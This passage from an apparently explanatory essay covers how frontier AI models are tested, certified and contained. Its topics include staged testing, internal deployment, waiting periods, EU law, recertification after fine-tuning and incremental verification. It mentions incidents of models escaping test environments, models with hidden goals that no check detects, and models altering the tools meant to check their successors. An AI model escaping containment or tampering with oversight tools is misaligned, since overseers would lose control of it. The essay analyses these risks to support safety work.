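If they watch each run and stop at the first attempt, the chance falls to about 1%. This assumes they notice every attempt and do one run at a time, which slows the test.

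Testers can also start with the safest checks, examining the weights first, then running the model without tools, then with simulated tools and finally with real ones. If the model fails at any stage, they can skip the riskier stages that follow. But a pass without tools is limited evidence of how the model behaves with them, and the model may already have had access to tools during reinforcement learning. In that case the developer would also have to contain the training run and check copies of the model saved during it.

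The law may not cover this period. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce their risks, but it exempts research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October the Commission's AI Office asked leading developers, among other things, whether they run models in environments the models cannot escape. Some lawyers argue that the exemption means the Act does not cover such testing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans disagree and think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

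### Use inside the laboratory

A check completed just before release may also come too late if the developer's staff already use the model. A model that writes code or runs experiments inside the company can affect the company's internal systems. It can also affect the next model by changing the training data, the training software or the tools that will check that next model.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes a law that would move the checks earlier. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally. Government testers or licensed outside testers could block internal training as well as releases, according to a summary by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The law would also require a waiting period before a significantly more capable model could help improve the next one.

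Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen, and staff can still use a new model for safety and security work while they check it during that time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, also mentions that Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

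The wait is mainly meant to slow the process by which AI speeds up its own development. It also leaves time for checks, some of which take longer than others. If a test consists of 3,000 tasks of eight hours each, 72 copies of the model can finish it in 14 days, but working out why the model failed some of those tasks may take people much longer. A wait that ends on a fixed date gives no protection if the checks are unfinished or the model has failed them, so the testers' power to block matters. If a serious fault came to light on day 60 and the model had been doing research since day 15, the developer would have to review 45 days of its work.

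Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how much such waits would slow AI progress. In the model of AI progress they used, which comes from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The effect is small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Gould and Bostock consider this a weakness of the proposal, since Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. The same estimate suggests that a developer would lose little progress by finishing the checks before using a new model for research.

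### What can be prepared before the model exists

Nobody can check a model before training has produced it, but much of the work can be done earlier. Developers can write the specification, build the checking tool, prove the tool sound and try it on smaller models. If the proof succeeds, they know in advance that

for every model M, if Check(M) = pass, then M satisfies S.

This is the same kind of theorem as the one about a verified compiler validator. It covers models that don't exist yet, but it doesn't imply that training will ever produce a model that passes.

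Some people want alignment methods validated before anyone builds the systems they are meant to govern. A supporter of checks could reply that it is enough to know that any model that passes has the property. A developer who uses only models that pass will then never use one without the property, however unreliable the training is. This also remains true when the training method changes, whereas a theorem about today's method may not apply to the method that produces the system people are worried about.

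This reply assumes that a model does nothing until it has passed. The summer's incidents happened during testing, so a rule against using unchecked models would not have prevented them. The reply also assumes that the developer will set aside a failed model after paying to train it. Amodei himself writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". The Straits Times notes that laboratories must balance safety against pressure from investors.

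A larger difficulty is that nobody has a sound check for honesty or for the absence of hidden goals. For these properties, the conditional claim would rest on trials in which a tool found faults in smaller models, and those results would have to carry over to the larger one. Validating a training method on small models has the same weakness. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, training on insecure code affected some large models but not smaller ones. This suggests how the results could fail to carry over, since a tool can't be tested on a fault that small models don't have.

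The conditional claim also doesn't help anyone decide whether to start training. If no known method produces models that pass, a developer with an excellent check will discover this only after building a series of unsafe models. Bengio and colleagues aim for a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous model, which would help directly with that decision.

For a narrow property, such as a collision-avoidance rule, a sound check prepared in advance can be enough, because the network cannot act before it passes the check. For a frontier agent, advance validation also requires evidence about containment, how well the check works on larger models, and what training is likely to produce.

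Developers already have to make some decisions before there is a model to check. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the time to improve the models' alignment and protect their weights better, and will extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory. One of Amodei's proposed rules would likewise block the training of more capable models unless safety and security improve to match.

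### When a certificate expires

A certificate doesn't wear out with age, but it applies only to the model and conditions it describes. Developers change both.

Fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the function the network computes. An old proof can still hold after a small change if it established a large enough margin. Suppose a verifier proved that the right answer's score leads every other score by at least 0.5 throughout a region. If fine-tuning changes no score by more than 0.2 anywhere in that region, the lead can shrink by at most 0.4, so the answer stays the same. Someone still has to prove the limit of 0.2, which means verifying a claim about two networks at once.

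A similar argument works for failure rates. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two disagree, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of disagreement.

Suppose the old version passed 3,000 cases without a failure, and the old and new versions then agreed on all of 3,000 fresh cases. The old version's failure rate and the rate at which the versions disagree are each at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, so the new version's failure rate is at most 0.2% with 90% confidence. The second set is easier to assemble because nobody has to supply the correct answers. This method suits classifiers better than chatbots, since two versions of a chatbot rarely word an answer identically.

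Quantisation also changes the weights, and Doula and Mühlhäuser's results show that coverage can get worse when the settings change after calibration. A developer who quantises a model before release should therefore check the quantised version.

Giving a model new tools doesn't change its weights, so a proof about the network's outputs on a stated region of inputs still holds. But the model now receives search results and error messages that may lie outside that region, and its outputs, which used to be only text, may now trigger a purchase or delete a file. A failure rate measured in conversation doesn't account for either change.

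Memory has a similar effect. If a system saves notes and adds them to later prompts, the same model can respond differently to two users who ask the same question. A test with empty memory covers only new users. A proof could cover all users if it held for all possible memory contents, but it would then have to cover a far larger input region.

If a model keeps learning from its work, each update produces a new model. A developer could try to certify a range of weights instead of a single set. Suppose a verifier proves that a property holds as long as no weight moves more than 0.01 from its starting value, and no update moves any weight by more than 0.0001. The property then holds through the first 100 updates, whatever the model learns. Software could block any later update that would move a weight outside the range until someone had checked the model again. This would guarantee the property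 for a short stretch of training, though current bounds are probably too loose to do this for a large model.

### Reusing an earlier proof

Checking a new version of a model from scratch wastes work if little has changed, so incremental verification tries to reuse results from earlier checks. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) does this for a series of related questions about one network.

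Their method records what branch-and-bound rules out. In the earlier example, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with x between −1 and 1, the claim is that y is at most 1.5. The verifier finds no counterexample with x at least 0 and stores this as a "conflict". If someone then asks about the same claim for x between −0.5 and 0.5, the verifier can again rule out counterexamples with x at least 0, because the new region lies inside the old one. Elsaleh and colleagues prove that such reuse is sound whenever the network is the same and the new question's input region and set of forbidden outputs lie within the old ones.

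In larger networks, a conflict is a combination of neuron signs. A SAT solver, a program that solves problems with true-or-false variables, combines the stored conflicts. If neuron 3 can't be positive when neuron 7 is positive, or when neuron 7 is negative, the solver infers that neuron 3 must be negative, and the verifier skips every case in which it is positive.

Elsaleh and colleagues added conflict reuse to the verifier Marabou. In one experiment, they searched for the largest change to an image of a handwritten digit that leaves the network's answer the same. The search tries one size after another, and each attempt reuses conflicts from attempts with larger sizes. Reuse cut the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds. The verifier still finished only 185 of 1,000 images within the time limit, up from 160.

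In another experiment, the questions came from a system that was learning to certify a controller for docking spacecraft. When a question took too long, the verifier halved the input region and carried over the conflicts it had found. Excluding the 189 of 680 questions that needed no halving, the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speedup of 1.92 times. In the worst case, one more neuron of uncertain sign doubles the number of cases and cancels these savings.

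The proof of soundness doesn't extend to a network whose weights have changed. If fine-tuning changed the example network to y = 1.6 × ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the stored conflict would be false, since y is 1.6 at x = 1. A verifier that relied on that conflict would miss the counterexample.

For changed networks, Elsaleh and colleagues point to earlier methods such as IVAN, which uses the old network's successful case splits as a guide. In the example, the verifier would again split at x = 0 but recalculate the bound on each side, and find that the claim still holds for negative x and fails for positive x. Because the bounds are recalculated, a badly chosen split would slow the check but not make its result wrong. The speed-ups of 1.35 and 1.92 are for repeated questions about one fixed network, so they don't show how much time a developer would save on each new version.

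### The cost of checking every version

A developer needs to prove a result about a training procedure only once, but must check every model. If the proof takes F person-weeks and each check takes c, the proof takes less work than the checks after F/c models. For example, if the proof took six person-years, as CompCert's did, and each check took six people two weeks, the proof would save work after 26 models.

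In practice the comparison is less favourable to the proof, because a developer who changes the data or adds a training stage may need a new proof long before the 26th model. Checks also take less effort when most of the work is automatic, as it was after Gross and colleagues had worked out their proof strategies.

Developers also pay for the models that fail the check. If only one model in four passes, the developer pays for four training runs and four checks, on average, to get one usable model. A guarantee that training usually succeeds would save most of that money, even if the developer still checked every model.

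### After a failed check

A developer can keep using an older model if a new one fails its check, just as a compiler can keep the code it had before a failed optimisation. If Gould and Bostock are right that the best model in use is only slightly behind the new one, the developer loses little by doing this. But the older model needs a certificate that is valid for its current tools and users. It may also have the same fault, if it was trained similarly and passed an earlier check that couldn't detect it.

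The developer can also restrict the new model's use. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests. Restriction works well when the failure has clear limits. For example, a model that is unsafe only with internet access could be used without it if it passes a check under those conditions. Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from misuse but doesn't help if the model behaves badly when it does research.

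Retraining may remove the fault, but it produces a new model that needs its own checks. The check that the original model failed may be less informative the second time.

Whatever else the developer decides, it has to guard the failed model's weights or delete them, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's restrictions.
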